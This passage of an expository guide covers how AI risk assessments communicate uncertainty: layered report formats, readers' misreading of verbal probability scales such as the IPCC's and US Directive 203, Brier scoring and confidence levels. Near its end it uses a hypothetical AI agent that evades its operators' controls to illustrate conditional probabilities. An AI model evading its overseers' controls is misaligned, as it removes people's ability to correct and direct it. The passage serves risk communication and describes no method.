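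Dutch environmental researchers had already seen how quickly they could lose trust. In 1999 De Kwaadsteniet, a statistician at the National Institute for Public Health and the Environment, publicly criticised the institute's use of models. According to PBL, this set off a debate in the press and in politics about the reliability of environmental data. Although the dispute was not about a hidden footnote, it helps to explain why Dutch agencies produced so much guidance on uncertainty.

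PBL advises putting crucial uncertainty information, along with the definitions readers need to interpret it, in the layers that most people read. It also warns against putting anything essential in a text box, because some readers skip boxes. Kloprogge and colleagues recommend that analysts, supervisors and communication specialists develop the table together, so that when one of them later shortens the text, the others can check the cut against the plan. They add that the main report can include more detail if the background report will come out well after it.

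The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on food risks, sorts readers into three levels in its 2019 guidance on communicating uncertainty: entry, informed and technical. Communication specialists write for the entry and informed levels, and the scientists who made the assessment write for the technical level. This makes clear who is responsible for each version, which the Dutch table leaves to the team. The scientists need to check the version that most people will see, because they do not write it.

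The 1:3:25 format, which the Canadian Health Services Research Foundation promoted for research reports, allows one page for main messages, three for an executive summary and 25 for the full report. Its main advantage is that anyone can count pages, so an author cannot easily argue for an exception. But page limits do not help a writer decide which caveat to keep when the page is full. The planning table is better for that.

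### The layers of current AI assessments

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* resembles the Canadian format, but with a much longer last part. Bengio and colleagues begin with one page of key developments and a three-page executive summary, followed by about 140 pages. A separate Extended Summary for Policymakers falls between the executive summary and the full report in length. The one-page list covers only what has changed since the first edition in January 2025, so it is not quite a page of main messages. It lets officials who read that edition catch up in a few minutes, but the executive summary is a better starting point for someone new to the subject.

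The report has also been layered over time. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that an annual report could not keep up with the field, so they published a shorter "Key Update" between editions. The International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025), published on 15 October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The *Second key update* (2025), published on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. A policymaker who needed only one of these subjects could read one short document, but anyone who wanted the whole picture in December 2025 had to combine both updates with the January report and work out which of its passages the updates had superseded.

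The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers some subjects at three depths within its 46-page report. AI agents, for example, appear in the executive summary, in a section of cross-cutting findings and in the chapters on separate domains. The contents page acts as another layer because most headings in the cross-cutting section are complete claims, such as "Artificial intelligence can erode the shared reality". A reader who stops there learns eight things the panel believes but sees none of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues use topics as headings, such as "Cyberattacks" and "Loss of control". These cannot mislead anyone, but a skimming reader learns no findings from them. Claims seem the better choice if the writer hedges each one as carefully as a sentence in the summary.

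Outside the report, the panel's web page links to a press release and a message from the co-chairs, and the panel plans thematic briefs on fast-moving issues. United Nations staff have added a layer that the panel did not write, an explainer for UN News by Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, with the headline "Why the world needs to act now". The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it could hardly have published that headline. Members of the public who read only the explainer may well think that the scientists called for action.

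The UK AI Security Institute switched from separate documents to layered versions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 but had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* for governments, industry and the public, as a web page with an executive summary and as a PDF. The report comes with the short list of findings, a government press release (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*) and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

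The factsheet is an example of an outer layer that claims too much. It describes the report as showing what frontier AI systems "can and cannot currently do". It is hard for any test to prove that a system cannot do something, and a civil servant who takes "cannot" literally might drop a safeguard as a result.

Recent editions of the Stanford AI Index, an annual collection of data about AI, open with a short list of takeaways, and each chapter begins with its own highlights. Many people use the Index to look up one trend, such as investment or published papers, so finding the right chapter matters more to them than having the whole report at three lengths. For a reference work like this, layers within each chapter make more sense than one long summary at the front.

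### Do layers help readers?

Few researchers have tested layered AI assessments on readers. The closest trial concerns impact assessments, which describe the risks and benefits of a particular use of AI. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a card that condenses an impact assessment into a few boxes and grids. They recruited 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts, and a group of 105 members of the public that matched the census by age, sex and race.

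Each participant used the card for one imaginary system and a full report for the other. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car-park camera that reads number plates. After reading about each system, participants wrote an email recommending or opposing it. Two of the researchers, who did not know which format a writer had used, scored the emails out of 5 for how specific and well argued they were.

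| Readers | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Every group did better and finished sooner with the card than with the report. Members of the public with the card even outscored compliance experts with the report. The gain for experts is more surprising, since they might be expected to manage with a dense document, and it weakens the usual assumption that short versions are only for laypeople.

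These results call for caution. The people who scored the emails had helped create the card. They scored the quality of the arguments, and a reader can argue well for a decision that the evidence doesn't support. The report had the same content as the card in a more descriptive form, so the trial does not separate the effect of brevity from that of a clearer layout. The card is designed to include a code that links to the full report, but nobody had both, so the trial compared one layer with another and could not show whether people would go from the card to the report when they needed to.

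Some participants wanted more than the card. Seventy per cent of the public preferred it, compared with 58 per cent of both developers and compliance experts, and one developer suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues conclude that cards should not replace reports, particularly when someone has to back up a claim that a system complies with the law. They also cite an earlier test of AI model cards by Bracamonte and colleagues, in which non-experts found the shorter cards easier to understand but trusted the AI slightly less after reading them.

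Medical trials suggest something similar. Santesso and colleagues (2015) randomly gave members of the public either the usual plain-language summary of a medical review or a redesigned one, and the second group better understood the treatment's benefits and harms. Both groups had a summary, so the trial shows that the design of the top layer matters, but it doesn't test whether a layered report is better than a single text. Brandt and colleagues (2017) tested a multilayered clinical guideline on doctors, most of whom preferred it to the standard format. However, people can prefer a format without understanding the content any better.

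The evidence is weaker for policymakers. Petkovic and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies of evidence summaries for health policymakers and managers. They concluded that summaries were probably easier to understand than full reviews, but that it was unclear whether summaries increased use of the evidence. A summary may therefore help ministers understand an assessment, but whether they act on it also depends on other factors, such as budgets and elections.

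Online privacy notices illustrate a risk of layering. A layered notice is a short page in a standard form that links to the company's full policy. McDonald and colleagues (2009) asked internet users questions about what companies did with their data. People with layered notices answered faster but less accurately than people with ordinary policies. Nobody did reliably well in any format, so ordinary policies aren't a good model either.

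This result probably differs from the card trial's because the tasks were different. The card contained everything people needed to write the email. A short privacy notice cannot cover every question, and a reader who finds nothing about a practice may assume the company doesn't do it, instead of opening the full policy. If so, a top layer saves time safely when it contains the answer or makes clear that the answer is elsewhere. For example, the summary of the coding-agent test could say that the evaluator tried only one kind of restriction, which the chapter describes. Without that sentence, an executive might assume the 1.5 per cent applied to every rule the agent has to follow.

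### What each format costs

A single text is the easiest to maintain, because errors need correcting in only one file. If it is short enough for everyone to finish, it is also the safest, because no reader can miss a caveat by stopping at the wrong layer. An evaluator's ten-page report on one model may need no layering beyond a good first paragraph. A single text works less well as it gets longer, because most people read only the summary of a long report, which makes the summary a separate layer even if the authors didn't plan it as one.

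Each extra layer is another text to update, and it can become inconsistent with the others, especially when a different person writes it. The UN panel's executive summary states that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If a later study found a faster rate, the panel would have to change eight files (the executive summary in six languages and the full report in two), then check the press release and any documents that quote the figure. If the panel's judgement changed, rather than one number, it would have to rewrite sentences in every version and check that the translations still agreed.

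Publishing an update as a new document avoids this work but leaves the old text in circulation. A new edition doesn't always fully replace the old one either. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2025 edition is still the latest in the series on those subjects, but a reader who goes straight to the 2026 report may never learn that it exists.

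Translations tend to cover only the summary, and they take time. The UK government published the 2025 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2025) on 29 January and added translations of the executive summary to its web page on 18 February, after world leaders had met at the AI summit in Paris. A team that expects to translate only three pages should write the summary to stand alone, because many readers will read nothing else.

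Separate documents take the same work to update and translate, and their readers no longer share a common account. Two audiences can compare their versions, and any difference in tone will look like a difference in honesty, even if each writer was only answering a different question. Versions that differ because some material is secret raise further problems. The best protection is to base every document on a shared list of findings, each with the caveat that must go with it. When the list changes, the team can then see which documents to correct.

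Despite these drawbacks, separate documents are sometimes the only format that works. A parent deciding whether to let a child use an AI companion could read the UN panel's whole report and find plenty of evidence but no advice, because the panel does not make recommendations. A longer summary would not help her. A school or health service would have to write its own guidance from the panel's findings, under its own name.

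To choose a format, the team can write down, before drafting, the question that each main audience will bring, in the words those readers would use. If the questions are the same and the answer is short, one text is enough. If the questions are the same but some readers want much more detail, the team should use layers. If the questions differ, it should write separate documents from the shared list. The team should then keep only the versions that a named person will correct, in every language, when a finding changes, because a few versions that agree are more useful than many that conflict.

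Whatever the format, a caveat that could reverse a reader's decision belongs in every version, next to the finding it limits. For the coding agent, the caveat is that 200 runs are too few to tell whether it meets the developer's limit. If the press release has no room for this caveat, it should leave out the 1.5 per cent figure too.

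## Saying how likely something is

Every layer of an assessment, from the press release to the annex, may have to state how likely something is, and people who agree on the wording may not agree on its meaning. In March 1951, US intelligence officials issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia, concluding that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had supervised the text, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

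Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, although they had all worked on the sentence and accepted it. He writes that this shook him perhaps more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. An official who would have sent help to Yugoslavia only if an attack was more likely than not would have sent it on Kent's reading but not on the lowest one.

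Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five expressions to odds. "Almost certain" meant about 93 per cent, give or take 6, and "probable" meant 75, give or take 12. "Chances about even" covered 40 to 60 per cent, "probably not" 20 to 40, and "almost certainly not" 2 to 12. The chart had no expression for a 15 per cent chance. Kent had started with 11 expressions but cut the number because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. He kept "possible" for important things whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted analysts to use it without adjectives such as "serious".

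The chart never became official. Some colleagues pasted it on their office walls and others laughed at it. Kent called his most determined opponents "poets" because they thought that writing about human affairs could convey only a general sense of the odds. He conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer sets it out. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion survey, found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, and much disagreement on other expressions. The argument continued for decades. According to an article published by the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, and nearly forty years later the intelligence agencies were still revising their rules.

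### Two scales with the same words

Many organisations now have a probability scale, a fixed list that ties words to numerical ranges. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the one that climate scientists use. American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US agencies.)

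| Term | IPCC | US Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (US) | 99–100 per cent | 95–99 per cent |
| Very likely | 90–100 per cent | 80–95 per cent |
| Likely | 66–100 per cent | 55–80 per cent |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (US) | 33–66 per cent | 45–55 per cent |
| Unlikely | 0–33 per cent | 20–45 per cent |
| Very unlikely | 0–10 per cent | 5–20 per cent |
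| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (US) | 0–1 per cent | 1–5 per cent |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with an 85 per cent chance "very likely", but a climate scientist would call it only "likely". The analyst can also use "likely" for a 60 per cent chance, which is too low for that word on the scientist's scale. The two scales overlap on "likely" only between 66 and 80 per cent, and on "very likely" only between 90 and 95.

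The scales also differ in structure. The American ranges do not overlap, so "likely" excludes anything above 80 per cent. The IPCC's ranges are nested, and "likely" means 66 to 100 per cent. A reader who applies the American scale to a climate report will wrongly think that "likely" rules out a 90 per cent chance. The IPCC's 2001 report defined "likely" as 66 to 90 per cent, so the word covers a wider range in later reports.

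Other bodies define *likely* differently. It means 66 to 90 per cent at the European Food Safety Authority and 60 to 90 per cent at NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a 2022 article. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) compared the British Defence Intelligence scale, which then put *likely* at 55 to 70 per cent, with the American one. They found it startling that two such close allies disagreed on every phrase. The British scale also had gaps, so an analyst who put the chance at 87 per cent had no word for it. An AI assessment will probably reach officials from climate, food safety and defence ministries on the same day, and each may read "likely" differently without realising it.

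### What readers take the words to mean

A reader who has never seen any of these scales relies on ordinary usage, which varies with the person and the subject. One person may always take "likely" to mean at least a 50 per cent chance, and another at least 75 per cent. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, gives this example and reports that most studies find individuals fairly consistent in their own usage but quite different from one another, though some dispute that individuals are consistent.

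The meaning of a word like "unlikely" depends partly on the event, because people use such words to describe how bad an event would be as well as how probable it is. Patt and Schrag, in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003), gave each of 152 science students at Boston University one of four short questionnaires. Half of the students played a television weather forecaster and chose from the IPCC's terms to describe an event with a 10 per cent chance. The other half played viewers who heard that an event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose the probability range they thought the forecaster meant. Within each half, some students considered a powerful hurricane that might hit Boston and others an early flurry of snow.

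The forecasters tended to choose stronger words for the hurricane than for the snow, though the probability was the same. The two groups of viewers heard identical words, but their most common answer was 1 to 10 per cent for the hurricane and 10 to 33 per cent for the snow. In ordinary conversation the two habits cancel out, because speakers exaggerate dangers and listeners discount the exaggeration. Writers who follow a fixed scale stop exaggerating, but their readers may still discount what they read. In Patt and Schrag's example, a hurricane would do $10 million of damage. If its chance is 10 per cent and readers think it is 5, they prepare for an expected loss of $0.5 million instead of $1 million.

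This is worrying for AI assessments because readers may discount probability words most when the harm would be worst. Some discounting is reasonable, because disasters are usually rarer than nuisances and a listener with no other information should take that into account. Each student in the experiment answered only one question, about the weather, so the result shows that the habit exists but not how strong it would be in a minister reading about engineered pathogens.

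The main experiments on the IPCC's probability words come from the psychologist David Budescu and his collaborators. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) paid 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois $10 each to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability its authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's scale at any time by clicking a button. The rest saw a numerical range beside each probability word, either the IPCC's full range or a narrower one inside it.

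| Term | IPCC's meaning in 2007 | Median estimate without a range in the sentence | Median estimate with a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90 per cent | 86 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Likely | Over 66 per cent | 67 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Unlikely | Under 33 per cent | 33 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Very unlikely | Under 10 per cent | 33 per cent | 17 per cent |

When the sentence gave no numerical range, the median reader took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean 33 per cent. This probably overstates the problem, because some sentences contained a double negative, such as the one calling it very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Double negatives do not explain the results for "very likely", which a quarter of the volunteers put below 70 per cent. The researchers found it hard to believe that any IPCC author had meant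 a figure so low.

Giving volunteers a button that opened the scale helped only a little. Excluding "more likely than not", which was not on the official list, 13.5 per cent of their ranges lay wholly inside the IPCC's, compared with 6.1 per cent for volunteers who had only the sentences. Putting a range beside the word helped more, cutting the share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's definition from 53 to 41 per cent.

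Budescu and others then ran a much larger version, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised the results for an IPCC meeting in Oslo. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Printing the ranges beside the words raised the share of estimates that matched the IPCC's definitions from about 27 to about 40 per cent. It also made readers of different languages interpret the terms more similarly, which is relevant to the UN's AI panel because its executive summary exists in six languages.

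Even after the improvement to 40 per cent, six answers in ten fell outside a range shown on the screen. But the measure is strict, since an answer of 89 per cent for "very likely (greater than 90 per cent)" counts as wrong, just as an answer of 20 per cent does. Some participants may also have let their own views about the climate affect their answers, although the question was about what the authors meant.

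### Where to put the number

Budescu's studies suggest that if readers have to look up the scale, most won't. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Verbal probabilities*, using the American intelligence scale. They showed 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports. Some readers saw the numerical range in brackets after the probability word, some saw it when they moved the cursor over the word, some could open the full table in a new window, and some had no guidance. Only the brackets made a large difference. Agreement with the official scale averaged 66 per cent with brackets and 32 per cent with no guidance.

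Wintle and colleagues' scoring penalised readers for being precise, because it measured how far a reader's own range overlapped with the official one. Suppose that a reader takes "likely", officially 55 to 80 per cent, to mean 60 to 70. The answer lies entirely inside the official range but scores only 40 per cent, because it covers 10 of the 25 points. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, re-analysed the data without this penalty. Agreement rose under every condition, but the differences between the formats stayed much the same, so the results still support using brackets.

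The result matters for layout. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), an article about Budescu's research, pointed out that the IPCC put its numbers in a footnote to the summary for policymakers and in a box in the technical report, both places that hurried readers skip. Hiding the numbers on a web page until the cursor passes over the words did little for readers in the experiment, and a printed copy would lose the numbers altogether.

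Experts, too, often read probability phrases differently from the official scales. Ho and colleagues asked 27 British intelligence analysts how well various percentages fitted each phrase. The analysts' readings matched the British scale 56 per cent of the time and the American scale 53 per cent, though for most phrases they were closer to the American scale than to their own. A scale the researchers built from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts matched 79 per cent of the time. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists who had written for the IPCC and found that even their readings agreed only partly with its guidance. These samples are small or specialised, but they give little reason to leave the numbers out of a chapter for experts.

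### Who gets the decision wrong

Suppose an assessment states that criminals will "very likely" use cloned voices to rob customers of a certain kind of bank within a year, where "very likely" is intended to mean a chance of at least 90 per cent. One such bank would lose £10 million, but it can prevent the loss by replacing its telephone security for £8 million. Under the cost-loss rule, it should do so if the chance of the loss is above 80 per cent. The readings below come from Budescu and colleagues' experiment.

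| Reader at the bank | Reads "very likely" as | Expected loss, on that reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reader, word with range | 90 per cent | £9 million | Pays, correctly |
| Median reader, word alone | 86 per cent | £8.6 million | Pays, correctly |
| A reader in the lowest quarter | Under 70 per cent | Under £7 million | Does not pay, wrongly |

The median reader puts "very likely" above 80 per cent, and so gets this decision right even without a number. Readers who put it below 80 per cent get it wrong. They make up at least a quarter of all readers, since a quarter put it below 70 per cent, but fewer than half. A bank that makes this mistake saves £8 million but should expect to lose at least £9 million, so the misunderstanding costs at least £1 million on average.

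If the new security system cost £8.8 million, the threshold would be 88 per cent. The median reader given only the word would then also decline to pay, while the median reader given the range would still pay. An author who tests a draft on typical readers at only one threshold could therefore miss a problem that appears at another.

The opposite error is easier to overlook. Suppose an assessment describes a different attack as "very unlikely", meaning under 10 per cent, and the bank could prevent a £10 million loss for £2 million. Protection is worth buying only if the chance of an attack is above 20 per cent. The median reader given only the words would put the chance at 33 per cent and buy protection worth less than £1 million. With the range, the median reading was 17 per cent, which is too high but below the threshold. Vague wording can make readers spend too much on small risks, as well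 as making them complacent about large ones.

### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two expressions can convey the same probability and still lead to different decisions. Most low-probability terms on official scales are negative, such as "unlikely". Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, compared these with positive versions such as "a small probability". Readers assigned similar percentages to both, except that one of two samples gave higher percentages to the positive wording for middling probabilities. But "unlikely" drew more attention than the positive wording to the reasons an event might not happen.

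In a role-playing experiment, 55 participants acted as landslide experts who decided whether to evacuate an area. They earned 20 points for a necessary evacuation, lost 5 for a needless one and lost 50 for failing to evacuate before a landslide. With the negative wording, 11 per cent of their decisions were failures to evacuate before a landslide and 17 per cent were needless evacuations. With the positive wording, failures fell to 6 per cent and needless evacuations rose to 31 per cent.

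The participants made more mistakes with the positive wording, 37 per cent against 28, but scored more points because of how the game awarded them. If p is the probability of a landslide, evacuating is worth 20p − 5(1 − p) points on average and staying is worth −50p, so evacuating is better whenever p is above 1/15, or about 7 per cent. Missing a landslide loses so many points that wording that makes people more willing to evacuate raises their scores. The same wording would lower scores in a task where false alarms lost more points than misses.

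A developer could write that its model is "unlikely" to help a novice make a pathogen, and a campaigner could write that there is "a small chance" that it will. Both may accurately describe the same test result, but the developer's version will tend to reassure. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both sides of a probability, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. An assessment could put the chance that the model helps at 3 per cent and the chance that it doesn't at 97 per cent. This takes a few more words but gives the author's preference less influence over what readers think about.

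### The case for words

The reasons for using words are better than this evidence might suggest. Experts often cannot agree on a number. Patt and Schrag argue that if authors had to give one, they might omit an uncertain outcome, and that a vague sentence about it would be better than nothing. Readers may also find a percentage odd when it applies to something that can happen only once. A 10 per cent chance of catching malaria on a trip means that about ten in a hundred travellers catch it. We cannot count AI disasters across a hundred worlds in the same way, so a percentage for one expresses a degree of belief, which many people find more natural to put into words.

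Ho and colleagues add that people overwhelmingly prefer to communicate uncertainty in words, partly because a precise figure may imply knowledge that nobody has. They also mention a less admirable reason, that numbers may expose the author's mistakes. For example, a panel that writes "may" in 2026 can never be shown to have been wrong, unlike one that writes "80 per cent".

Practical writers complain that scales are cumbersome. A commentator in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes sitting through debates on whether something was likely or very likely when "likely" would have served the customer. The commentator writes that analysts are "quite unlikely (yes, less than 30 percent of the time)" to use the Directive 203 scale. The complaint about pointless debates is reasonable, but the quoted sentence also supports pairing words with numbers, because even an opponent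 of the scale added a figure to "quite unlikely".

The objection about false precision applies to a single figure such as 83 per cent, but much less to a range. "Between 60 and 90 per cent" is at least as honest about disagreement as "likely", and it shows readers how wide the disagreement is. Budescu and colleagues suspect that readers' interpretations of a word often differ more than the authors' estimates did. If so, the word makes the assessment seem vaguer than the evidence. In their experiment, volunteers who were given a narrower range also gave narrower ranges of their own, so a writer can use the width of a range to show how much the authors know.

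### What precision is worth

Even if the writers can give a more precise number than a word like "likely" conveys, it may not be worth printing. How much information rounding loses depends on how well they can tell one probability from another, which forecasting researchers have a way to measure.

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the average score is

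p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The term p(1 − p) is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and (p − q)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. Take an expert who can distinguish events with a 58 per cent chance from those with a 78 per cent chance. On the Directive 203 scale she must call both "likely", and a reader who takes the middle of the range will assume 67.5 per cent for each. The penalty is (0.58 − 0.675)², or about 0.009, for the 58 per cent events and about 0.011 for the 78 per cent events, which raises the scores by about 4 and 6 per cent. If the expert could not tell the two kinds of event apart, rounding would not have raised the scores.

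In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested whether forecasters can make finer distinctions than verbal scales allow. They took a very large set of numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, rounded them into ranges like those of common verbal scales, including the one for intelligence analysts, and scored them again. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so some of the detail lost in rounding was real information. Tournament questions have clear answers that arrive fairly soon, so the result should also apply to a question like whether AI agents will pass a certain test by next December. It is less certain to apply to whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century.

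The Brier score also understates the harm done by rounding very low probabilities. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers 0 to 1 per cent. Suppose a government can prevent a £10 billion loss for £50 million, so that prevention is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 0.5 per cent. It should act if the chance is 0.9 per cent, when the expected loss is £90 million, but not if the chance is 0.1 per cent, when the expected loss is £10 million. Mistaking one chance for the other adds only 0.000064 to a Brier score, but it reverses the decision. Many of the most serious questions about AI are of this kind, and for them a writer who has a defensible estimate should give it as a number, such as "about 1 in 1,000", and not rely on the lowest term on a verbal scale.

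In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested the worry that numbers make officials reckless by looking so solid. The national security professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read verbal ones, and more open to gathering further information. The results are less reassuring about people writing assessments, because when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among the poorer estimators.

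### What to print

For a mixed readership, the best format is a word and a numerical range in the same sentence whenever the likelihood matters. Some readers prefer the word, while an executive can compare the range with a threshold and a researcher can check the forecast later. The range should fit the particular judgement. Budescu and colleagues propose that the scale supply a default range and that writers narrow it when the evidence allows, so that one event is "likely (66–85 per cent)" and another "likely (80–90 per cent)".

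For the bank, this might produce the sentence "Criminals will very likely (90 to 95 per cent) use cloned voices to steal from customers of at least one large British bank by the end of 2027." The date and the phrase "at least one large British bank" matter as much as the percentages. Budescu and colleagues found that vaguely described events are a separate source of confusion, since two readers can agree on what "very unlikely" means and still disagree about which changes count as "large" or "abrupt". In AI assessments, "serious harm" and "loss of control" cause the same confusion, which a probability scale can't remove.

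Authors can find out whether they agree before they publish. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend that each team member write down an estimate before the group discussion, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. If Kent's board had done this in 1951, its members would have seen that their estimates ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. They could then have discussed their disagreement about Yugoslavia or published the range.

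Choosing the scale itself is harder. Ho and colleagues, and Budescu in his advice to the IPCC, want official ranges to follow ordinary usage. In British and Australian samples, the IPCC's ranges matched about a quarter of readers' estimates, while scales built from readers' own answers matched between 41 and 50 per cent. But one of those scales, built from American answers, defines "likely" as 40 to 75 per cent. An assessment that used it could call an event likely when it had only a 40 per cent chance of happening, and an opponent would be quick to point this out. Changing definitions also makes an organisation's old and new editions harder to compare. It seems better to borrow an established scale, preferably one without overlapping ranges, and rely on the printed numbers to correct any misreading of the words.

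Many readers will still misread the likelihood even with numbers, which only partly remove the tendency to drift towards 50 per cent. American participants in Juanchich and colleagues' study matched the IPCC's "very unlikely" 65 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for British students, so an author can't predict from one group how well another will understand a term. Context also affects how people remember a number. Patt and Schrag describe an experiment in which people learned that a traveller had a 30 per cent chance of catching malaria. Those who believed the destination was Calcutta later remembered a higher figure than those who believed it was Honolulu.

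The format also doesn't help when authors can't estimate a probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, because the phrase means a probability of 33 to 66 per cent. Kent would have written "possible" without giving odds, which is still a sound rule as long as authors don't use the word for anything else. Whether they know enough to state a probability depends on the strength of their evidence.

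## Saying how strong the evidence is and where experts disagree

Two evaluators each estimate a 70 per cent chance that an AI agent will complete a certain kind of task. One has watched it succeed in 7 of 10 attempts, the other in 700 of 1,000. Then the agent completes only 3 of its next 10. If both evaluators add the new results to the old, the one with the small sample now has 10 successes in 20 attempts and lowers the estimate to 50 per cent. The other has 703 in 1,010 and still estimates about 70 per cent.

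The evaluator with ten attempts could report "70 per cent likely, low confidence". The 70 per cent is the best estimate available, and "low confidence" means that it could change a lot with more evidence.

A reader who has to decide today should usually treat a 70 per cent estimate the same way whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. The strength of the evidence matters to a reader who can wait or pay for research. For example, a firm that can spend £6 million to prevent a loss of £10 million should do so if the chance of the loss is above 60 per cent, so at 70 it should pay. If the evidence is strong, the true chance might lie between 68 and 72 per cent, and no further study would change the decision. If the evidence is weak, the true chance might equally well be 50 or 90 per cent. A study that settled the question would then be worth up to £500,000, because half the time it would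 show a 50 per cent chance, and the firm could accept an expected loss of £5 million instead of spending £6 million.

Some combinations of likelihood and confidence make no sense. A research note by the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence staff, gives the example of analysts who write with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. If their evidence is weak, they shouldn't be almost certain. An analyst with a single source might put the chance of invasion at 98 per cent if the source is right and 30 per cent if it is wrong. If the source has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the overall chance is 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 30, or about 71 per cent. Reporting "98 per cent, low confidence" would leave the analyst's doubts about the source out of the number.

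### How the IPCC builds confidence

Mastrandrea and colleagues ask climate authors to judge the evidence and the agreement among experts before they assign a confidence level. Evidence can be limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research point the same way. Agreement can be low, medium or high. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and rises with both evidence and agreement. No formula sets the level, so two teams could reasonably assign different levels to the same evidence. Under the guidance, confidence must not be read as a probability, so authors can't convert a level into a percentage.

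How much the authors know determines what they print. The examples here are invented.

| What the authors know | What the IPCC asks them to print | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little to say what drives the outcome | Evidence and agreement only | Whether AI companions make teenagers lonelier: limited evidence, low agreement |
| The direction of an effect but not its size | Confidence, if possible | AI has made phishing emails cheaper to write (high confidence) |
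| A range | Likelihood if possible, otherwise confidence | Agents will complete 40 to 60 per cent of these tasks by December (medium confidence) |
| A probability | Likelihood, if confidence is high or very high | A new model will very likely (90–95 per cent) pass this test by December |

An author who follows these rules will rarely write "70 per cent likely, low confidence", because under them weak evidence is a reason to omit the probability. This is reasonable for climate science, which has a century of measurements. Applied strictly to AI, it would remove almost every probability from the chapters on the most serious risks. Some of those probabilities would be useful despite the weak evidence. For example, a reader who would act on a 10 per cent risk could use an uncertain estimate of 70 per cent.

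Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend a different approach, taken from risk science, in which assessors give a probability and label the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. They point out that the label doesn't measure the quality of the assessors' work. A careful team with scarce data may have to write "weak".

Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to judge the certainty of a cause and its effect separately when one finding depends on another. This advice suits AI, where many warnings are conditional. Assessors might think it 90 per cent likely that a certain kind of agent would evade its operators' controls if a company built one, and 10 per cent likely that any company will build one by 2030. The chance of both is 9 per cent. If an editor cuts the condition, readers will see a 90 per cent chance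 of evasion instead.

### How authors and readers mix up the scales

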